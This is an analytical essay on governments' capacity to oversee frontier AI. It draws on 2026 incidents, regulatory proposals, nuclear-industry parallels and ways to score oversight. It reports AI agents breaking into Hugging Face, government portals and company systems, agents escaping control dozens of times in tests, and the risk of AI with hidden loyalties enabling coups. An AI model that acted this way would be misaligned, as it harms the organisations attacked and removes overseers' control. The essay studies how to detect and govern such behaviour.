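| 16 July | The public | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Agents had attacked its own systems | Its own investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents had also attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 5 August | Security specialists | The order of events inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
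| 26 August | The public | How the agents had behaved and cooperated | METR and Redwood researchers |
| By 16 November | California's attorney general | Agents had escaped control more than 80 times in tests, the state alleges | OpenAI |

No government discovered any of these events. Some officials may have heard about them privately, but legislators seem to have depended on the news. On 4 September, seven weeks after the attack became public, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the incident as "widely reported". She did not know whether anyone had been obliged to tell the British government, and asked what reporting requirements applied to such events and whether they were adequate.

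The incident shows a flaw in reporting laws that fines can't fix. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery gives no warning until the developer discovers something. Here the victim knew first, and it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. An overseer that wants early warning should therefore also take reports from organisations that agents might attack, such as software platforms and cloud companies, and be able to match those reports with what developers tell it.

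Later disclosures followed a similar pattern. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, covers the weeks up to the end of September. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website.

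The companies deserve some credit, because OpenAI gave a detailed public account, let outsiders investigate and began a wide review of its agents' use of the internet, and developers themselves made several other disclosures. But journalists, victims and a private lab uncovered much of what a state with high informational capacity would have found out for itself. The European Commission's formal requests in October were the first sign of a public authority insisting on more than the companies had volunteered.

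### Do capable states hide AI failures?

These examples all concern information that fails to reach the state. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that a capable state can also stop information about failures from reaching the public. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on the officials who selected and drafted their documents. Niu thinks AI systems that summarise evidence and prepare decisions could make modern governments similarly dependent on them. Efficient digital administrations would handle mistakes internally, so fewer would become public controversies.

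To test whether this is plausible, Niu studied ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The AI Incident Database, which collects failures that the media and others have reported, supplied the measure of visibility. The measure of digitisation was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the range and quality of a government's online services from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the model is

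V(c,t) = a(c) + b × S(c,t−1) + k × t + e(c,t)

- V(c,t) is 1 if the database has any incident for country c in year t, and 0 if it has none.
- S(c,t−1) is the country's online service score in the year before.
- a(c) is a constant for each country, which removes lasting differences such as size or language.
- k × t is a steady trend over time, and e(c,t) is the error.

The estimate of b is −1.004. If a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance that the database had any incident for it in the next year would fall by about 10 percentage points. Niu found no clear link between digitisation and the number of incidents per inhabitant, and interprets the two results together as a sign that digitisation affects whether failures become visible at all.

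The statistical support is weak. The standard error is 0.498, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. With ten countries, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −2.1 to 0.1, which includes no effect. The result is significant at the 5% level in an alternative conditional logit model, but that model has to drop every country that had an incident in all years or in none. This leaves six countries and 48 observations, and the usual standard errors tend to be too small with so few countries. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 annual observations in the main model contain less information than 80 separate measurements would.

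The finding about the number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Niu says it applies once an incident has been recorded, but lists the same 80 observations for it as for the model that includes years without incidents.

Niu considers the most obvious rival explanation, that digitised states have fewer public failures because they are better at preventing them. An administration that hides every failure would have the same public record as one that has none, so these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Niu leans towards concealment because of two scandals in highly digitised countries. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated and often wrongful debt notices, and the Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In both cases, harm built up for years before the authorities corrected it. These cases show that governments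 can stay silent about failures for years, but two famous scandals can't show how common this is.

Press coverage is another possible explanation. The database relies heavily on reports in English, and elsewhere in the study Niu finds that "coordinated" market economies, a type that usually includes Germany, were about 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident than "liberal" ones, which are mostly English-speaking. The constants in the main model remove fixed differences of this kind, but not changes over time such as the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which a steady trend describes poorly.

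The most serious problem is that the data don't match the proposed mechanism. Many incidents in the database involve private products such as chatbots and self-driving cars. Running good online services, such as tax filing, gives a government no obvious way to keep a car crash out of the news. A better test would count only failures in governments' own use of AI and compare the public record with what auditors later found in the files.

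The study is therefore weak evidence that digitisation hides AI failures, but its warning about silence applies to frontier oversight in another way. When a government evaluator finds a flaw before release and the developer quietly fixes it, the public record stays empty, as if the evaluator had found nothing. An assessor should ask the evaluator for a log of the problems it has found and what the developer did about each, and should never treat a low number of public incidents as evidence of good oversight.

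### Estimating what nobody reported

Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish appear in a second catch. An assessor can use the same method on incidents. If developers report n₁ incidents, outsiders such as victims and journalists discover n₂, and m incidents are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that developers report 20 incidents and outsiders discover 10, of which 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 incidents. The two lists together contain 26, so about 24 remain unknown to the overseer. If 8 of the 10 had been on both lists, the estimated total would be only 25, and developers would appear to have reported 80% of incidents instead of 40%.

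The method assumes that an incident's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. That assumption probably doesn't hold here, because dramatic incidents are easier for everyone to notice. The overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so the result is best read as a minimum. Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident, which would be difficult because SB 53's definition is narrow. Inspectors could avoid much of the bias by examining a random sample of each developer's test logs, which would be as likely to include dull incidents as dramatic ones. They would need regular access to the logs and enough expertise to recognise incidents the developer had missed.

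## Where the frameworks stop fitting

Political scientists developed their ideas of state capacity by studying how governments tax and police people. Those ideas assume that capacity means reach across a territory, that it accumulates slowly, that the state owns the means of ruling, and that more of it is better. Frontier AI challenges all four assumptions, though defenders of each have a reasonable reply.

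### Reach: a few companies, often in another country

The emphasis on reach comes from Mann's idea of infrastructural power. It suited taxing and policing, where a state with more reach could expect better results. A tax office that works only in the capital, for example, misses most taxpayers.

A state's reach over its population and territory is a poor guide to its capacity to oversee frontier AI. Denmark can find and tax almost every resident, but no company trains frontier models there, so Danish officials have no developer to inspect. The American government does have developers to inspect, and it needs to reach only a few office buildings and data centres. Most states, like Denmark, have no frontier developer, so a high score for reach adds little to their ability to oversee frontier AI.

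A state without a frontier AI developer may still control something that developers need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands more influence over AI than its size would suggest, but that influence works slowly. Blocking the sale of a machine can delay a chip factory, but it can't make a developer fix a model within a week.

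Restricting access to customers works faster. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes rules modelled on those of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Cloud companies, resellers and businesses could not offer a foreign model until a new body had certified it. Anyone deploying a model with published weights would have to meet the testing requirements and attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Determined individuals would get around these rules, but Thomas expects businesses to account for most of the use and much of the risk.

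A government's leverage over foreign developers depends heavily on the size of its market. A developer would probably change a model to keep its European customers, but it might leave a small country rather than write a separate safety report for it. For a state that hosts no developer, an assessor should ask what a developer would lose by refusing a request, and how soon.

### Pace: capacity that goes out of date

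A good tax office remains useful for decades because people go on earning wages and owning land. Researchers miss little by measuring this capacity once a year, and Besley and Persson could assume that it never decays. An AI evaluator's knowledge goes out of date much faster.

| Event | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI previews o1, then announces its successor, o3 | 12 September to 20 December 2024 | 99 days |
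| The US government fills an average vacancy | 2023 | About 100 days |
| OpenAI goes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | August 2025 to June 2026 | Under 11 months |
| Most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act take effect | After Congress passes it | 18 months |
| The EU goes from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | More than 5 years |

If an agency had advertised for a specialist on the day OpenAI released o1, the recruit would have started at about the time the company announced o3. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

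The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a new model doesn't make every old rule useless. A duty to report a break-in makes as much sense for GPT-5.6 as for GPT-3. But the numbers and technical terms in rules do go out of date. Caputo argued in early 2025 that even the AI Act's word "model" was becoming a problem, as systems and agents built from models became important sources of risk.

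Legislators can keep such details out of the statute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model can face the stricter duties if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it does. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, and the Commission must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expects officials to rely on the number anyway, since it is the only criterion they can use to decide where to look first. Thomas would start with a threshold of 10^26 and let the supervising agency replace it with a capability test.

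This kind of delegation moves the work from the legislature to an agency without reducing the capacity the state needs. The agency must notice when a rule is out of date and know what to replace it with. If it takes nine months to design a test and major models appear every four months, it will always be behind.

The alternative is to slow the industry down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of Congress, would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, without waiting 18 months. But an agency can enforce a limit on capability growth only if it can measure that growth, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had a very wide range even after eleven weeks inside the company.

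### Separation: companies own the means of rule

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber described how rulers had once depended on vassals who brought their own horses and weapons. The modern state took over these means of administration, and its officials now work with equipment and files it owns. Most researchers who study state capacity assume this arrangement. A tax inspector may be slow or corrupt, for example, but does not rely on taxpayers for office equipment.

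Frontier developers have most of what an overseer would need: the experts, the computing power and the records of how models behaved. The state is also their customer and promoter. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting between officials and 24 technology companies about the Genesis Mission, a programme to spread AI through government science.

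Political scientists have two main accounts of why companies in this position get their way. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) argues that because governments need businesses to invest and hire but can't order them to, officials consider what business wants before anyone lobbies them. In a later essay, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom added that unwelcome reforms are punished automatically. Individual companies expect lower profits and invest less, without anyone having to organise a protest.

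The American executive order of June 2026 fits this account fairly well. Newsday reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30. But ordinary lobbying may also have mattered. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the change as a victory for the industry's campaign against heavier oversight.

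Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why business sometimes loses political fights. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that managers usually prevailed when voters paid no attention, because politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. That advantage shrank once an issue became prominent. AI became much more prominent in 2026, and by December Congress had three serious bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

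Congress has passed none of the bills, so they aren't yet evidence that the companies have lost. Culpepper's argument also implies that the industry's influence will return when officials define terms and thresholds, since few voters follow that work. An assessor can learn more from who drafted a law's technical annex than from the speeches that preceded the law.

Linda Weiss argued in *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998) that governments in East Asia gained capacity by working with companies, an arrangement she called "governed interdependence". The companies stayed independent and shared what they knew, while the government set the goals and made its support conditional on results. On this view, an overseer can rely on engineers borrowed from a developer and still be strong if it decides what they test and can penalise a company that doesn't cooperate.

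Recent American policy has the first half of this arrangement. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord on AI with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed dates to implement it. By 31 December, each is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The government has therefore got companies to accept common goals within months, much faster than the EU did through legislation.

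The second half is missing here, because the pledges are voluntary and the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The East Asian governments Weiss describes could withdraw cheap credit from a company that missed its targets. The US government could similarly withhold contracts, and Thomas suggests making compliance with safety standards a condition of federal purchases. But as a customer, the government can also push for fewer restrictions, as the Department of War did with Anthropic.

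### More is better: a state strong enough to abuse AI

Much of the interest in state capacity came from concern about governments too weak to collect taxes or end a civil war, and more capacity usually improves such governments. The political scientist Barry Weingast pointed out in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Researchers have mostly studied that danger in work on democracy and dictatorship rather than in work on state capacity.

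AI makes it harder to set aside the risk that a capable state will abuse its power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order. AI systems loyal to a few people could do the same work without refusing. A state that could decide which models exist and how they behave might use that power to watch or silence its critics. In the dispute over Anthropic's ban on using its models for mass surveillance, officials would have had more leverage if they could also have vetoed the company's next model.

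Keeping the state weak does not prevent abuse, because company executives could pose the same danger, according to Davidson and his colleagues. They propose safeguards that include auditing models for hidden loyalties and limiting any one person's exclusive access to the most capable systems. Someone has to carry out those audits, so preventing abuse partly requires more capacity to audit models.

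The body that approves models should also be separate from the military and intelligence agencies that want to use them. A law can restrict its orders to named dangers, require written reasons and let a court review the orders. Each of these steps adds delay, though an emergency order that expires after a few weeks would avoid most of it. Thomas argues that in the United States only a private non-profit board can be formally independent, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

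The power to order changes to a model is much easier to abuse than the ability to test it, because the changes affect everyone who uses the model. If a government gained this power and also abolished judicial review, its oversight would be faster but no better. An assessor should therefore rate the power together with the limits on it.

### Koonin: regulate what a government can see

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. But he thinks conventional methods of regulating the development of more capable models face constraints that no regulatory design can remove.

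One constraint is verification. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, so inspectors have something to look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI has no equivalent, because a company training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like one forecasting the weather.

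Countries also act out of self-interest, keeping agreements that require little sacrifice and abandoning those that require a lot, and falling behind in AI would harm a country militarily as well as economically. The benefits of AI also create domestic opponents of restraint, such as oncologists and farmers, whom governments did not face when they gave up nuclear weapons.

Koonin uses these constraints to criticise a proposal to supervise AI developers the way examiners supervise banks. Banks can't escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

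This argument is strong against a global treaty but weaker against domestic oversight of frontier AI. Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which is very hard to hide. A company that depends on American chips, investors and customers would also find it hard to move abroad. Anthropic's quick obedience to the Commerce Department in June shows only that a developer can't escape US jurisdiction overnight, but regulators of other industries often have no more leverage over companies than that.

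Koonin's argument gets stronger over time, however. Ball estimated in 2025 that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that only a $1 billion project can produce today would cost $10 million in two years, and many more organisations could then produce it without anyone noticing.

Koonin still wants developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body that could require fixes. He also wants more spending on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks and on interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings to try to find out what it has learned.

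Defending every hospital, water company and power station takes infrastructural power in Mann's sense, so the traditional measures of state capacity become more useful as a government relies more on resilience.

### Ball: private regulators with a public licence

Ball thinks a central regulator would be the wrong instrument even if a government could build one. Developers would try to influence it, and so would teachers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI threatens, who have reasons to seek rules that make the technology less useful. Ball also expects good oversight to depend on AI tools, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also fail to fund work that both parties support. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, although its budget has grown since he wrote.

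The private regulators that Ball proposes instead would publish standards and audit each developer they certify once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government commission that licenses the private regulators could investigate them and take away their licences, but it would have no broad power to write its own rules.

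Ball's main safeguard against lenient regulators is that when a regulator loses its licence, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators. But there are so few frontier developers that one regulator might certify most of them. Revoking its licence would then expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might tolerate poor work to avoid that.

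The scheme also depends on the courts, because a company that doesn't expect to lose lawsuits over misuse gains little from protection and may not join. The protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so the ordinary courts would still have to handle an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

### A regulator paid for by the industry

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who have to join it and fund it through fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argues that most of its money would probably have to come from industry, because it would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. Companies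 would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version that would report to the SEC. A draft executive order was circulating by late August, but the title of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* indicates that it made little progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead prefers a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a release from its first day.

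Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, think an industry-funded body could work if its founders get the design right. Two of the three have done related work in government, Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Their conditions are:

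- No industry money should pay for writing the standards. Companies can pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public service carry out the evaluations.
- Any funding agreement should guarantee access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.
- The body should settle how it will handle secret findings before it has any. Intelligence officials could help it understand threats but would not write its tests.
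- Evaluators need stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job is more than a step towards employment at a developer.
- Certificates should cover a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date.
- Allied governments and public-interest groups should have seats from the start.

The access condition is probably the most important for informational capacity. FINRA's examiners know what a brokerage's accounts should contain, but an AI evaluator without guaranteed access would see only what each developer chose to show it. The standards condition may be the hardest to meet, since the main attraction of the FINRA model is that industry pays for it.

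Thomas would address the money problem differently, by charging the companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. He would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Staff could then earn about $1 million a year, which Thomas thinks Congress would never allow for civil servants.

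A government that relies on a private regulator still needs a capable agency of its own. Under Thomas's plan, the supervisor would approve every rule, write its own if the private body failed to act, hear appeals and decide which companies had to join. American constitutional law is one reason for this supervision. Thomas notes that private rules cannot take effect without government approval, and Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA exercises executive power without properly appointed officers. The Cato Institute explains that an appeals court concluded FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body could face the same limit if it tried to shut a developer out of the market, so the government would need people who could review the decision quickly.

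The Cato Institute (2026) describes how gaps in stockbroking's self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's authority over private regulators in 1975. A government that chooses self-regulation because it lacks expertise may therefore have to acquire that expertise later, perhaps after a failure.

The table compares what each approach would still require of the state.

| Capacity | Koonin's agenda | Ball's private regulators | Self-regulatory body |
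|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Money for defence and research | A modest budget for the commission | A budget for the supervisor, and perhaps for writing standards |
| Legal | Power to demand records and require fixes | Courts that developers fear, and power to revoke licences | Power to make membership compulsory and decide appeals |
| Administrative | Examiners who can judge a developer's records | Staff who can recognise a poor audit | Staff who can correct or replace a weak rule |
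| Informational | Confidential access to developers' files | Access to audits and the evidence behind them | Guaranteed access to models, shared with the supervisor |

Private money can pay for most of the testing under the last two approaches, but not for the state's own judgement of its quality, because the funders would be the ones under examination.

### How nuclear power handled the same problems

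American nuclear power was also a concentrated, technical industry that the government wanted to succeed. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote reactors and regulate them. Critics thought promotion weakened regulation, and Congress abolished the agency in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975, and promotion went to a different agency. Separating the two jobs took two decades, which is a discouraging precedent for governments that now buy, promote and oversee AI at once.

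Congress had also limited the nuclear industry's liability through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped damages from a single accident at $560 million, most of which the government would cover. Ball proposes similar protection for AI developers, but they could refuse certification and keep operating, whereas reactor operators already needed a government licence.

The closest parallel to a self-regulatory body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the electricity companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which included engineers from other plants, inspected each plant and gave it a confidential grade. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes much of the institute's success to the companies' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all.

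The institute's inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put heavy pressure on the company's board, and senior executives left in 1988. The institute's criticism became effective once the public regulator had shown that it would act, which supports giving an AI supervisor real powers of its own.

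The commission also stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear plant. The SAFE AI Act would do something similar by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations. Permanent inspectors would have a much better chance of learning about an escaped agent before its victims did. They might also come to see things as the company does. The nuclear commission tries to reduce this risk of capture by moving its inspectors to a different site after some years.

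Two differences limit the comparison between nuclear power and AI. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a rival could use what it learned from an inspection. Nuclear power also changed slowly. The company behind the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023, so inspectors had fifteen years to learn the design. An AI inspector who took even two years to learn a model would finish after almost everyone had stopped using it.

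## Finding the limiting dimension and rating a government

The limiting dimension is the one that, if improved, would help oversight most. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, it was legal power. An assessor of AI oversight needs to identify the limiting dimension before advising a government on what to strengthen first.

### The case for each dimension

Hanson and Sigman explain that researchers disagree about how the dimensions of state capacity relate. Some treat them as separate abilities that matter for different tasks. Cole, for example, argued in 2015 that administrative capacity helps states enforce human rights treaties while other kinds do not. Others single out one dimension, usually taxation or information, because it supports the rest. Tilly, and Besley and Persson, expect several dimensions to develop together, so a weakness in one can hold back the others.

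In AI oversight, each of the four main dimensions has a serious claim to come first.

Information has the simplest case for being the limiting dimension, because officials can't investigate, test for or forbid something they don't know about. The AI Act's duties had applied to OpenAI for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). But information is of limited use if officials can't interpret it, as with the bare count of control failures that California says OpenAI gave the state.

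The argument for expertise is that somebody has to make sense of the information. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, used an example from the Industrial Revolution to argue for institutions with deep expertise. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But the 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter mills, make rules and punish offenders, so the precedent is better evidence for giving experts legal powers than for hiring experts first.

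Supporters of legal power can reply that a company is free to ignore even the best advice. Legal power can also help a government get information. In the months before the European Commission gained enforcement powers, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But a government with strong powers and poor information can easily use those powers on the wrong target, as the US Commerce Department may have done in June.

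Money is the first priority if it can buy the other three dimensions. It pays for testers, lawyers and computing, and in Besley and Persson's model a government buys better courts with tax revenue. But money can't buy access if a company refuses to grant it. METR's study of Anthropic was inexpensive but still needed the company's permission.

### What would have changed the outcome in 2026

An assessor can use the events of 2026 as a rough test by asking, for each episode, which missing capacity would most likely have changed the result.

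| Episode in 2026 | Missing capacity | What might have gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office struggles to get access to Mythos | Legal | Enforcement powers a few months earlier would have let the office demand access |
| The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Administrative | Testers with a secure place in the decision might have led officials to a narrower order |
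| The White House pauses CAISSI's public reports | Administrative | An office with more autonomy could have kept publishing |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Informational | Inspectors with access to test logs might have noticed the agents first |
| California's SB 53 does not cover the break-in | Legal | A wider definition of an incident would have required a report |
| Anthropic declines to give British MPs the full METR report | Legal | A right to see the evidence in confidence would have settled the matter |

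Law appears three times in the middle column, more than any other dimension, but in all three cases officials lacked the legal power to obtain information. Adding the Hugging Face break-in makes four episodes out of six in which a public body didn't know enough about what was happening inside a developer. The most plausible reading is that informational capacity limited oversight most in 2026, and that a legal right of access would often have been the quickest way to improve it.

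Money doesn't appear in the middle column, but it still matters because a lack of it usually harms oversight indirectly. For example, an agency may be unable to afford an expert and, years later, miss a flaw that the expert could have noticed. An assessor who looks only at the final failure will blame the lack of expertise.

Six episodes can't support a precise ranking. Almost all of them involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and the list leaves out any dangerous event that stayed secret, so it probably understates how often governments lacked information. The entries in the right-hand column are also guesses about events that didn't happen. For example, the Commerce Department might have issued the same order even if it had listened carefully to its testers. The cases do count against simply recommending more spending, since a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have changed any of the six outcomes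 quickly.

The limiting dimension also depends on the regime. Under disclosure rules, developers regularly send the government documents, so the limit is likely to be its ability to check them. Requiring approval before release solves much of the access problem, because a company that refuses to cooperate can't sell its model. The government is then likely to be short of skilled testers who can finish on time. Under liability rules, the people who sue can hire their own experts, and the outcome depends more on whether courts can make a developer hand over its records. In a voluntary scheme, the evaluator's reputation is likely to matter most.

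### Three rules for combining scores

Once an assessor has judged the four dimensions, someone will usually ask for a single number. Suppose that F, L, A and I are scores from 0 to 4 for fiscal, legal, administrative and informational capacity. Three common ways to combine them are

average = (F + L + A + I) / 4

geometric mean = (F × L × A × I)^(1/4)

minimum = the lowest of F, L, A and I

Each rule makes a different assumption about whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. The average assumes perfect substitution, which means that a point gained on one dimension cancels a point lost on another, whatever the starting scores (Caperna 2023). *Aggregation methods*, Caperna's training slides for the European Commission's research service, illustrates the problem with a meal that scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste. Its average is 5.5, so it beats a meal that scores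 5 for both.

With the geometric mean, a high score can only partly substitute for a low one, so the unsafe meal drops to 3.2 while the balanced one stays at 5. With the minimum, a high score cannot substitute for a low one at all, so a government's oversight rating equals its lowest score.

Two invented governments, Examiner and Enforcer, show how much the choice matters. Examiner has plenty of money, skilled staff and good information, but hardly any legal power. Enforcer has broad legal powers but is mediocre at everything else.

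| | Fiscal | Legal | Administrative | Informational | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.28 | 1 |
| Enforcer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.38 | 2 |

The averages are identical because both sets of scores add up to 10. Examiner's scores multiply to 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 27 and Enforcer's to 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32, and the fourth roots of these products are 2.28 and 2.38. Rated by the minimum, Enforcer scores 2, twice Examiner's 1.

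The choice of rule also affects which reform looks better. If Examiner gains one point of legal capacity, its product doubles from 27 to 54 and its geometric mean rises to 2.71. If it gains a point of fiscal capacity instead, the product rises by only a third, to 36, and the geometric mean reaches 2.45. The average rises to 2.75 in both cases, so it favors neither reform. The minimum rises to 2 with the legal reform and stays at 1 with the fiscal one.

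Caperna gives a similar example from an index of basic needs, in which a country scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. An extra point for sanitation raises the geometric mean by about 20%, while an extra point for water raises it by only about 4%. If the country gained a point for water but lost one for sanitation, its geometric mean would fall by almost a third, although its arithmetic mean would stay the same.

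This arithmetic doesn't prove that law is Examiner's limiting dimension. Using the geometric mean assumes that balance is valuable, so an extra point always raises the result most when added to the lowest score. The conclusion depends on that assumption. Doubling the product also raises the geometric mean by just 19%, so it doesn't mean twice as much oversight. And the formula leaves out how hard each point is to gain. If a legal point required a ten-year fight in parliament and an administrative point required six good recruits, Examiner might reasonably hire first.

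The product also depends on which numbers the scale uses. If the assessor scored from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, Examiner would have 4, 2, 4 and 4, and an extra legal point would raise the product by half instead of doubling it, even though the government was the same. Caperna notes that averages need quantitative information, and these scores are ordered judgements. Nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

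For AI oversight, the average is probably the worst of the three rules. A government has to find out about a danger, understand it and make a company act, and a huge budget can't make up for being unable to do the last of these. But the minimum is too strict, because some strengths partly offset weaknesses elsewhere. A good team of testers can partly make up for poor access by examining models after their release, and a strong law can secure information that an agency couldn't get by asking. The geometric mean best suits this mix of essential steps and partial substitutes, as long as the assessor publishes the four scores beside it. The OECD warns that people often misread composite indexes because they can't see how the producers made them. The standard guide to building such indexes is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's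 Joint Research Centre (JRC).

### A scale from 0 to 4

A score means little unless another assessor could reach it from the same evidence. The table describes three points on each scale, and a score of 1 or 3 falls between two of them.

| Dimension | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | No money for overseeing frontier developers | Enough to evaluate the leading developers' main models, with little certainty about future years | A secure budget for several years that covers many evaluations at once and the computing they need |
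| Legal | Officials can only ask | Officials can compel some steps, but with large gaps or a doubtful legal basis | Officials can demand information, test, fine and stop a model before or after release, and courts have upheld this |
| Administrative | Nobody on the staff can test a model | Skilled staff, but too few of them, or politicians can easily block their findings | Enough experts to test several models at once, stable leadership and protected findings |
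| Informational | Officials know only what developers publish | Officials regularly see leading models before release, but only with the developers' consent | Officials can inspect training and internal use, and check incident reports against a developer's logs |

The illustrative scores below apply this scale to the situation in early December 2026. A well-informed reader could set most of them a point higher or lower. The figures in brackets are the range the evidence allows.

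| Government | Fiscal | Legal | Administrative | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) |
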